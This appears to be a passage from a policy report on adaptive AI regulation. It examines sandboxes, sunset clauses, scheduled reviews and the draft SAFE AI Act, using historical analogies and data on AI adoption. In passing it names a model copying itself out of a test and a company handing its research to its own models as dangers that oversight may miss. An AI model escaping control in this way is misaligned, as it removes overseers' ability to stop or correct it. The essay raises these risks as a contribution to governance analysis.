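The best evidence on sandboxes comes from finance. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2016 for companies with new financial products. In its own *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), the authority says 146 companies applied to the first two rounds. It accepted 50, and 41 of them went on to test. About 90% of the companies that finished testing in the first round were moving toward a wider launch.

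Those figures can't show that the sandbox helped, because the authority had turned away about two thirds of the applicants and may have picked companies that would have done well anyway. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, by Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche, used a better design. Companies entered the sandbox in successive rounds, so the researchers could compare changes in funding between companies that had entered and those that had not. Entrants raised about 15% more capital, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents. The researchers think that investors found it easier to judge companies a regulator had examined, and that the companies' regulatory costs fell.

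Some selection bias may remain, because the authority could have noticed promise in firms that doesn't appear in the data. The larger problem is that the study measures funding and survival. EPRS (2026) lists three main benefits of sandboxes: regulators make better policy, innovators develop products that comply with the law, and consumers get safer products. Funding and survival are evidence about the innovators, but not about whether the authority wrote better rules afterwards or whether fewer customers lost money. An incrementalist needs to know both, because a sandbox that raised funding by 15% but from which the regulator learned nothing would be an industrial subsidy.

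### Laws that expire

A sunset clause makes a law expire automatically on a set date unless legislators vote to renew it. This shifts the burden of winning a majority from the law's opponents, who would otherwise have to repeal it, to its supporters. The law applies in full until that date. Unless it also requires an evaluation, legislators may know no more when it expires than they did when they passed it.

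The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 is a well-known test of expiry dates in legislation. Congress set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, extended them briefly, and made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. One of the other two let the government demand business records. Congress kept renewing that provision until 2015, when it stopped the government from using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. By then Edward Snowden had revealed the program. The expiry date forced Congress to make a decision, but Congress decided differently than before because of the information he leaked.

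Utah's AI law was also due to expire, in May 2025. A few weeks before then, the legislature extended it to July 2027. It also narrowed the rules on when a business must disclose that a customer is dealing with AI, so it gave the renewal some thought, but it had only one year of experience to draw on.

Laws can also lapse when hardly anyone wants them to. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share warnings about cyberattacks. Despite broad support in both parties, it expired on September 30, 2025, when Congress failed to agree on government funding, and it wasn't revived until November. The draft federal AI bill described in GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) would extend it through fiscal year 2035. That would avoid another lapse, but Congress could easily renew the law without examining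 it, because the renewal is part of a much larger bill.

These cases are too few to show how often legislatures renew laws automatically, but they show that the result depends on who benefits from inaction. If a law restricting dangerous AI expires in 2030, a developer that dislikes it only has to block the renewal vote. The same June 2026 draft would stop states from enforcing their own laws on AI development for three years. In that case, inaction would favor the states, because they would regain their powers unless Congress voted again.

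The EU's AI Act reverses the usual sunset clause, under which a power expires unless lawmakers renew it. The Act lets the Commission amend certain parts of it for five years at a time, and this power renews "tacitly" for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends. The Commission must report on the power beforehand, so lawmakers still have an occasion to reconsider it, but the burden of gathering support falls on those who want to end it. For a power to update safety rules, this seems better than ordinary expiry, because a busy parliament wouldn't let the power lapse by accident.

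### Reviews on a timetable

Scheduled reviews make a named body responsible for considering whether a law should change. Under the European Commission's *Article 112*, the Commission must consider once a year whether the EU should change the AI Act's lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must also consider wider changes, including to transparency duties and the supervision system. The text at artificialintelligenceact.eu also requires a report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that.

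After a review, the Commission can itself add a use to the high-risk list, and the change takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months (or six, if one of them asks for more time). Adding a practice to the prohibited list requires a new law.

The Digital Omnibus was such a law. It prohibits AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the system is for lawful general use and has adequate safeguards. The prohibition took effect on December 2, 2026. The regulation's stated reason for the change is the "deployment and widespread use" of these systems since the original Act. The amendment was fairly quick for European legislation and closed a gap, but it couldn't undo the making and sharing of images that had already happened.

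The same law also postponed much of the AI Act. Rules for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants will now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. Rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices will apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. According to the regulation's preamble, the reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time. So the largest correction to the AI Act so far was a response to slow institutions, and AI had not become less risky in the meantime.

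The delay will also have effects after it ends. A private company's high-risk system already on the market before the new date has to meet the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Years later, an employer could still buy the same unaltered hiring tool, and it would still be exempt. AI products change often, so many will lose the exemption, but the EU has given developers sixteen more months to obtain it.

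A simpler example is SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced models, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with two other state laws. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers. The law identifies a frontier model partly by the computing power used to train it, so its definition could become outdated if a more efficient method produced an equally capable model with less. The department can only advise, so the old definitions stay in place unless the legislature changes them.

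A 2025 US Senate bill, reproduced on congress.wiki, called for "adaptive governance strategies" to deal with the same problem of algorithmic efficiency. Adaptive laws are much easier to call for than to run. In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) searched American environmental, health and safety regulation and found very few programs that both revised their rules when new knowledge appeared and took steps to produce that knowledge.

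The regulation of fine particles in the air was one of the better examples of a law designed to adapt. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its standards every five years, and in the late 1990s Congress paid for a large research program on how particles harm people, which gave the agency new evidence to review. Even so, the agency has often missed the five-year deadline, and campaigners have gone to court to make it act. Any AI law that relies on review should probably include both a research budget and a right to sue when reviews are late.

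### What changes in eighteen months

The newest American proposal, the SAFE AI Act, relies less on fixed dates for revision. It would adapt mainly by letting officials set safety standards, so Congress wouldn't have to pass a new law each time a standard went out of date. Three members of Congress, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, published an outline on November 19, 2026, and the discussion draft followed on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from her office, Jacobs says the proposal is "built to adapt as the technology changes".

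*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes what those officials could do. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government's AI testing center could also require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and to have meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it prohibit fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

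Most of this would start 18 months after the law took effect, which Hashim calls "a very, very long wait". METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. Eighteen months is five doublings, or a 32-fold increase. If the trend held, a time horizon of three days when the law passed would grow to 96 days by the time most of the law began.

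The same arithmetic works for the other intervals. The last column assumes that progress slows and each doubling takes 7.2 months.

| Interval | Example | Rise at 3.6 months per doubling | Rise at 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Shortest objection period for a Commission amendment | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 1 year | EU and California yearly reviews | 10-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 18 months | Most SAFE AI Act measures begin | 32-fold | 5.7-fold |
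| 2 years | One SANDBOX Act waiver | 100-fold | 10-fold |
| 3 years | Proposed limit on state AI laws | 1,000-fold | 32-fold |
| 4 years | Wider EU reviews | 10,000-fold | 100-fold |

The bottom rows are not forecasts. A 10,000-fold rise would turn a three-day task into one of more than a century, and nobody knows whether the trend will last that long or what the measure would then mean. A 32-fold rise in time horizons also doesn't make AI 32 times as dangerous or spread it to 32 times as many workplaces. But even on the slower assumption, the first AI evaluated under the SAFE AI Act would be able to do tasks nearly six times as long as those the AI it was written for could do. The wait from today would also be longer than 18 months, because Congress hasn't passed the draft.

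This matters more for some kinds of rule than for others. A right to inspect test results stays useful much longer than a computing threshold like California's, which goes out of date. The draft SAFE AI Act relies heavily on such lasting powers, so it may be well designed for 2028 but still leave 2027 largely uncovered.

One exception is that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the law took effect. Starting this power early is sensible, but for the first year and a half the government would have it without the embedded evaluators who are supposed to recognize a dangerous model. It would have to depend on companies' own reports, existing government testing, whistleblowers or visible accidents. It would be better to put the evaluators in place first, or at least at the same time, partly because inspecting a model is much easier to reverse than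 halting it.

### Which premises do these laws need?

Sandboxes depend most on the reversibility premise. The authority must be able to stop the test, and a lawsuit must be able to make up for the harm. Both are realistic for a tool that renews prescriptions or screens job applicants, but not for a model that copies itself out of the test or for published weights. Harm must also show up in a small group within a year or two, which is a demanding form of the warning-time premise. Sandboxes are therefore a poor way to find the harms Gans worried about, which appear only when everyone uses a technology. They depend less on slow diffusion, provided the product stays in the sandbox until the test is over. If a competitor is already selling the same thing to the public, the regulator no longer controls the technology and is studying only a small sample of its use.

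A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date, but it doesn't undo the law's effects. Systems that companies released under a permissive law stay in use after it expires, and if a protective law expires by accident, people are unprotected until the legislature acts. A sunset clause therefore works best for a rule whose effects stop when it expires, such as a reporting duty that turns out to be useless. It also depends on evidence about the rule arriving before the expiry date, and on AI changing slowly enough that the rule isn't obsolete for most of its life.

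Scheduled review depends most heavily on slow diffusion and early warning, because a review changes nothing until someone acts on it. If a yearly review is followed by a year of legislation, a problem that appears just after one review could go two years without a remedy. Legislators could shorten this delay by tying reviews to events instead of the calendar. For example, a law could require a review whenever time horizons quadrupled, which would be about every seven months at the recent pace and less often if progress slowed. Legislators could also let the regulator make temporary changes that lapse unless the legislature confirms them. Neither measure would help with a harm that was already permanent when the review began.

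## Do past technologies show that adaptation works?

Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews help only if lawmakers have time to learn from what AI does. The main argument that they will have time is based on past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity, steamboats and self-driving cars, and Cowen compares it with printing. A comparison can be a good guide to how fast a technology spreads but no help in judging whether people will notice its dangers in time or be able to undo the harm.

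### Forty years of electric motors

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in the early 1880s. The economic historian Paul David pointed out in 1990 that the productivity statistics showed hardly any benefit for nearly 40 years afterwards. In 1900 motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*

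Much of the delay came from how the old factories were built. As Devine (1983) describes in *From Shafts to Wires*, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts and belts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. At first, owners used electric motors only to replace the engine. At one Connecticut textile mill, a motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts.

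The large gains came when each machine got its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in lighter single-story buildings that no longer had to hold up the shafts. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that manufacturing output relative to labor and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929.

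Narayanan's keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, uses this history to argue that AI agents won't be "drop-in replacements" for workers. That seems right for most offices, but redesigning factories was only one cause of the delay. David and Wright also blame the cost of scrapping factories that still worked, and electricity prices that didn't fall much until after 1914. Then mass immigration ended, and industrial wages rose 50 to 70% faster than prices in about a decade, which changed how factories hired and used workers. A company adopting AI doesn't have to scrap a working factory, and the price of a given AI capability is falling much faster than the price of electricity did.

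The pace of change was also very uneven over the 40 years. Motors supplied just over half of factory power in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929, so someone who looked at the record in 1900 and expected change to stay slow would have been badly wrong within twenty years. And David was measuring benefits, which can arrive much later than harms.

### Have adoption lags shortened?

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country. The average lag was 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39, so the average describes few technologies well. Countries adopted newer technologies faster than older ones throughout the period, including long before the internet.

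*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended this work to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones. The average lag fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000. Some of that fall may arise because nobody can yet observe a 30-year lag for something invented in 2005. But the earlier study found the same trend among much older technologies, so this limit can't explain all of it.

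The Knight First Amendment Institute essay expresses doubt that technology spreads faster today than it used to. The evidence is against this view if "spreads" means arriving in a country, but the view is more plausible if it means heavy use. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they used them. Fink and colleagues put intensity of use in developing economies at 53% of the level in advanced ones, though the gap shows signs of closing for the newest technologies.

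Whether to measure how soon a technology arrives or how heavily it is used depends on the worry. AI will transform a country's hospitals only when they use it heavily, which may still take decades. But a gang that wants to break into a hospital's computers needs only one capable model, so the relevant measure is the arrival lag, which has been shrinking. Chatbots reached most of the world within months.

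### What steamboats took to learn

Narayanan and Kapoor give examples of safety races that regulation ended, and steamboats are the best documented. Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807, and the first deadly boiler explosion came in 1816. One historian estimated that such disasters had killed about 3,270 Americans by 1848.

Some people knew very early what would help. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes a panel that Philadelphia's city council appointed in 1817. The panel recommended that boats carry two safety valves, one of them locked to prevent tampering, and that boilers undergo tests like those for gun barrels, but the state legislature ignored the advice.

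Nobody yet understood why steamboat boilers burst. After an explosion killed about 60 people at Memphis in 1830, the federal government paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out. Its researchers blew up boilers in a quarry and showed that a slow rise in pressure was just as deadly as a sudden jump. Many rivermen had believed that only a sudden jump could burst a boiler. The researchers reported to Congress in 1836 and 1837, but Congress still had not acted when the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing about 150 people.

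That July, Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*. Owners had to get their boilers inspected every six months, but they paid the inspector $5 themselves, and the law didn't specify what a sound boiler was. The law was much tougher once a boiler had exploded. A crew member whose negligence killed someone could get ten years' hard labor, and a court would presume negligence from the explosion itself unless the owner proved otherwise. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, found that the law had no measurable effect on safety. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay them. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to govern AI mainly through lawsuits.

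The second law, which the U.S. Congress passed in August 1852, created inspectors whom the owners didn't pay. They tested every passenger steamer's boilers once a year with water at one and a half times the working pressure. A failed test is a good example of a survivable failure that teaches something, because a weak boiler full of cold water splits without exploding. Inspectors could also license engineers and have a safety valve put beyond the crew's reach. Philadelphia's panel had asked for the tests and the locked valve 35 years earlier.

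The figures that Langlois and colleagues give for the western rivers, where most explosions happened, work out as follows:

| Years | Federal law | Explosion deaths per year | Deaths per billion miles traveled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–38 | None until late 1838 | 67 | 265 |
| 1839–52 | Weak | 111 | 92 |
| 1853–60 | Strong | 72 | 28 |

Opponents of regulation can point to the last column. Travel was becoming safer long before the strong law, as thousands of boilermakers and engineers made small improvements. But traffic grew so quickly that annual deaths rose. The same could happen with AI if the number of uses grew faster than each use became safer.

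The 1852 law seems to have worked. From 1853 to 1860, explosions per mile averaged more than 60% below the earlier trend. Better pumps and gauges had spread shortly before the law, so they may explain part of the drop. Langlois and colleagues suggest that publicly funded research may have done more for safety than the rules did. Their statistics don't test this, but it is possible. The Franklin Institute's report had a separate printing of only 500 copies, but a government report in 1849 carried long extracts from it to a much wider audience.

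The law mostly addressed explosions, which caused only 80 of the 474 deaths that Scientific American's *Loss of Life by Steamboats in 1860* counted that year. Major disasters also remained possible after the average improved. In 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis and killed more than a thousand people, more than all the explosions on the western rivers had killed in the eight years after the strong law.

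The country took 36 years after the first deadly explosion to pass a law that worked, despite warnings. It could withstand that delay because each explosion killed at most one boatload of people and left other boats undamaged.

### Planes, meat and self-driving cars

Meatpacking regulation came faster once the public was disgusted. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy meat and brutal working conditions in 1906, and Congress passed a meat inspection law within months. But workers had to wait until 1970 for a general federal law on workplace safety. Regulation ended the race to sell bad meat, but its record on worker safety, which the Knight First Amendment Institute essay also counts as a success, is much weaker.

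Aviation is a better model for adaptation. A 1926 US law required the federal government to license pilots and certify aircraft, and airlines had reason to welcome it because frightened customers stayed at home. Investigators can usually work out why a plane crashed, and what they learn applies to every plane of the same type. Regulators can also ground all planes of that type. They grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, but only after two crashes five months apart had killed 346 people.

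Narayanan and Kapoor's modern example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo had the best safety results and prospered. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and the company later sold its self-driving unit. A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street on October 2, 2023, and California suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxis the following year.

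Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety explains why these companies succeeded or failed. They may be right about Cruise, but four companies are a small sample, and the fourth, Tesla, was also aggressive, and they leave open how much that will hurt it. Alphabet, which owns Google and Waymo, could also afford years of caution, so money may explain both Waymo's safety and its success. And although they call regulation's role "small but helpful", they also say that Cruise fell behind in large part because it lost its license.

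The Cruise case shows how quickly adaptation can work under good conditions. The harm happened in public, everyone knew whose car it was, and the state could take the cars off the road. None of these conditions holds when an AI model helps someone on another continent plan an attack.

### Tellers, radiologists and translators

People who expect workers to adapt to AI often cite bank tellers. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers grew. Narayanan repeated this example in his July 2026 keynote. But teller numbers later fell as customers began to bank on their phones and banks closed branches. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the United States had about 600,000 tellers in 2008 and around 350,000 in 2023, and the bureau expected the number to keep falling.

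A study of bank tellers that ended in 2008 would have concluded that automation was good for them. For nearly forty years, it had at least done them no visible harm. Then a different technology removed the reason to visit a branch, and the number of tellers fell by about 40% in fifteen years. That decline was slow enough for many people to retire or retrain, so the case still gives some support to gradual adaptation. But it no longer supports the claim that automation creates more of the work it automates.

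Radiologists, who have thrived despite Hinton's prediction, are a stronger case so far. Narayanan says in his slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, that forecasters expect radiologists' employment to grow for decades, and that this doesn't seem to depend on any identified skill at which they beat AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. But if skill doesn't protect radiologists, then licensing, liability, habit and the rising demand for scans probably do. A government short of money could change the rules on licensing and liability fairly quickly.

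The evidence on translators is mixed, even from the same people. The keynote says that their employment has stayed roughly stable, although machine translation came close to human quality almost a decade ago. The 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay had named translators among the few occupations with "substantial job losses". The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 78,000 American interpreters and translators in 2023 and expected slight growth. Because it counts the two together, growth in interpreting for hospitals and courts could mask a decline in document translation. We also can't tell from a stable number of jobs whether translators now earn less by correcting a machine's drafts.

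### Lead, ozone and nuclear weapons

Leaded gasoline went on sale in the United States in 1923. The next year, several workers who made the additive went mad and died of lead poisoning, and in 1925 public health experts warned that exhaust might slowly poison everyone else. The government let sales continue and didn't begin to phase lead out until the 1970s. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in 2021. Lead from exhaust is still in the soil. The early deaths showed clearly that making the additive was dangerous, but they left it unclear whether exhaust would harm the public. The industry paid for most of the research that might have settled that question.

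The response to ozone depletion was more successful. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that gases in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to cut the gases in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. An incrementalist can reasonably cite the treaty as support, since governments tightened it repeatedly as evidence came in. But it was also a worldwide control with a timetable, adopted before scientists had fully established what caused the hole. Because the gases last for decades, the Antarctic ozone isn't expected to recover until around 2066. If the gases had been twice as destructive, taking the same thirteen years to respond would have left much more damage.

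Ordinary institutions had no time to adjust to nuclear weapons before they were used. The public learned of them when one destroyed Hiroshima in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. Nobody has reversed the invention, and about 12,000 warheads remain. Yet nonproliferation has done better than many people expected. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. That counts somewhat against the view that limits on dangerous technology always fail, though bomb-grade uranium is much harder to produce than a file of model weights is to copy.

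### Which comparison should count?

An insurer estimating a 60-year-old man's chance of dying this year could use the death rate for men his age, for smokers, or for marathon runners. If he belongs to all three groups, the insurer will get a different estimate from each and can't choose between them using the death rates alone. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

Choosing a comparison group is a worse problem for AI, because the groups are small and people choose them after they know how each technology turned out. If AI belongs with electricity and computers, we should expect decades of adjustment and no catastrophe, but if it belongs with nuclear weapons, we should expect rivalry between states and a permanent danger. Alexander's comparison with human species that displaced less intelligent ones is more frightening still. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of safety races has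 the opposite bias, since it consists of races that regulation ended (they discuss social media separately as an exception). No list could include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it.

Instead of deciding what AI resembles overall, we can choose a comparison for each question by asking whether the same cause is at work. Electrification is a good guide to how soon hospitals will reorganize around AI, because in both cases people have to change buildings, training and habits. It is a poor guide to whether anyone can withdraw a dangerous model. For that, what matters is who controls the copies and whether the harm continues after people stop causing it:

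| Case | First serious warning | Main response | Delay | What people could no longer undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | October 2023 | Permits suspended, October 2023 | 3 weeks | One person's injuries |
| Boeing 737 MAX | October 2018 | Planes grounded, March 2019 | 5 months | 346 deaths |
| Ozone-depleting gases | 1974 | Treaty, 1987 | 13 years | Decades of thinner ozone |
| Steamboat boilers | 1816 | Strong law, 1852 | 36 years | Thousands of deaths |
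| Leaded gasoline (US) | 1924 | Phase-out begins, 1970s | About 50 years | Lead in soil, harm to children's brains |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Nonproliferation treaty, 1968 | 23 years | Knowledge of how to build them |

The two quickest responses came where a regulator could order a known company to stop using machines that the regulator could find. Roughly the same is true of a hospital's AI system. A model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded is closer to the last row, and a quick response to it would have had to come before the weights were released.

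## Is AI spreading slowly enough for institutions to adjust?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to change the economy, as electric motors did. People who debate this forecast often cite figures that measure different things. Suppose an accounting firm gives all its staff access to a chatbot. A third of them might use it most days, a measure of frequency, and it might help with one working hour in sixteen, a measure of its share of the work. If the firm then stops hiring trainees and has partners check an AI's drafts instead, it has reorganized. A firm can give everyone access in an afternoon, but reorganizing can take years, and courts, schools and regulators mostly have to adjust to the reorganization.

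### Many users, few hours

Narayanan and Kapoor's figures for August 2024, 40% of American adults but at most 3.5% of work hours, came from a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. The economists have repeated the survey every quarter and now put the August 2024 share of adults at 45%. Their latest results appear in Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) and FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*:

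| Measure | 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 45% | 62% |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | 33% | 45% |
| Workers who used it for their jobs in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which it helped | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours it saved, by workers' own estimates | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The 6.3% share of hours is not comparable with the old range of 0.5% to 3.5%. The newer series starts at 4.1%, above the top of that range, so the method has clearly changed. Within the newer series, the share rose by about half in less than two years. The time saved averages about 53 minutes per 40-hour week across all workers, including those who never use AI.

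These readings are compatible with both slow and fast diffusion. The share of hours will reach half of all work in about thirty years if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, but in seven or eight years if it keeps growing by the same percentage each year.

Daily use of AI among workers is still uncommon. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reports that 10% of workers used generative AI every workday in late 2024. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts daily use among employees at 16% in August 2026. The surveys differ, so comparing them gives only a rough estimate of the increase.

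Bick and his coauthors describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks have an adoption rate above 50% among the people who do them. AI use is highest among computer research scientists (87.3%) and very low among licensed practical nurses (10.4%). A common measure of which jobs suit AI predicts that 61% of medical secretaries would use it, but only 16.8% do. In the full paper of the same name, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) suggest that privacy rules, liability and responsibility for safety hold back AI use in some kinds of work. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that AI will spread slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. However, people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, so use will probably deepen as workers gain experience.

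Figures for single industries are much less reliable. In computing and mathematical jobs, AI helped with 9.7% of hours in the last quarter of 2025 and 15.1% two quarters later, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026). Averaged over three quarters at a time, however, the share rose only from 10.2% to 12.2% over the whole series. In administrative services, the share appeared to jump from 1.6% to 8.2% in the same six months. Poleg warns that small samples alone can produce such swings, and averages the industry figures for this reason.

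The survey also misses work that agents do on their own, because it asks how long workers actively used AI. This flaw will matter more as AI improves. If agents took over whole projects, the measured share of hours could stay flat while AI did far more of the work. The problem is probably small so far, since a 2026 Epoch AI survey of workers found that AI rarely performs most or all of a task. But 20% of respondents said AI now handled at least one task they had previously given to a coworker or contractor.

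### Why do surveys of firms disagree?

Estimates of how many firms use AI range from a quarter to nearly nine tenths. In the Census Bureau's business survey, 25.0% of American employers had used AI in the two weeks ending November 1, 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four rich countries and put the share of firms using AI at 69%. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census figure with two others. The consulting firm McKinsey found that nearly nine in ten respondents' organizations regularly used AI, and the payments company Ramp found that 55.9% of its business customers paid for it in September.

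These surveys count different firms in different ways. In the Census figure, a roofing company with four employees counts as much as a bank. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that weighting firms by employment raised the share for around the start of 2026 from 18% to 32%. Ramp's data don't show whether anyone uses a subscription, and they leave out free tools.

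The Census survey is the best guide to the trend, as long as figures from before and after a change in wording are not treated as one series. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of firms said they used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10% did by late 2025. The bureau then began asking about use in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%. It rose to 24.6% by early October 2026. Later that month, the bureau replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*), but the result barely changed. Only about 10% of firms answered the survey around the start of 2026, so the level of AI use is less certain than the decimals suggest.

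Adoption rose by about eight percentage points a year under the broader question. Whether that is slow enough depends on the institution. The EU has delayed its rules for high-risk AI by sixteen months. If European firms adopted AI at the American pace, roughly another tenth of them would start using it during the delay.

AI companies' own data mostly measure how many people use AI. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used AI in the first quarter, up from 16.3% the quarter before. The United Arab Emirates had the highest rate, at 70.1%, and the United States came 21st, at 31.3%. The American figure is about half of Bick and his coauthors' 62%. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that Microsoft counts people who use selected websites and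 apps and leaves out AI built into other software, which may partly explain the gap.

Anthropic (2026) reported in March that in 49% of jobs, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. This estimate had barely changed since the company's previous report. It is cumulative, so it can be high even if few people in each job use Claude. Bick and colleagues also doubt that anyone can reliably sort chats by job without knowing who is typing. In OpenAI's data, more than 15% of chats count as editing documents, but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which the standard list of job tasks includes editing documents.

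### Have firms reorganized?

Most firms haven't changed much. Among American firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% use it only to help people with tasks, according to Bonney and colleagues. Of those that have used it to replace tasks, 71% have replaced only a few. In the Census survey, 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their employment over six months, 2.0% said AI had reduced it, and the rest saw no change. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia, 2026) describes even the firms that pay for ChatGPT's business version as "still actively learning" how to fit it into their work.

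Two findings suggest that this could change quickly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms that use AI in more functions, and spend more on changing their operations around it, are more likely to report job cuts. Workers' own use of AI is not linked to job cuts once those changes are taken into account. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that employment may stay steady until firms reorganize and then change faster. Reorganizing may also cost less than it did with electricity. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), which uses data from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, points out that a company can try a new digital workflow fairly cheaply.

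AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than the share of work done with AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd notes that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By his count, the companies reached $100 billion by July. That equals only about a third of 1% of American GDP, and some of the money comes from other countries. Much of the revenue could also come from a small number of very heavy users, who would hardly affect average use.

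Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes a case of heavy AI use. Supervised by one engineer, Claude translated the Bun software project, about 535,000 lines of code, into the programming language Rust in 11 days. Translation suits AI unusually well, because the old program shows what the new one should do. A hospital changing how it treats patients has nothing like that to check against. Still, programmers need no new building or license to work this way, so the decades-long forecast looks weakest for software.

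The evidence on jobs is mixed. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else probably explains part of the decline.

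If AI caused some of these losses, firms seem to be adjusting by hiring fewer beginners. That is gentler than mass layoffs, but governments could easily overlook it. Unemployment insurance mainly helps people who have lost a job, and a graduate who never found one may not qualify.

### Dangers that don't need wide adoption

All these figures describe large groups, but some dangers can come from a small one. Suppose an AI company with 5,000 employees handed all its research to its own models. Its staff would be about 0.003% of American workers, so the national share of hours would hardly change, and a survey of 5,000 people would probably include none of them.

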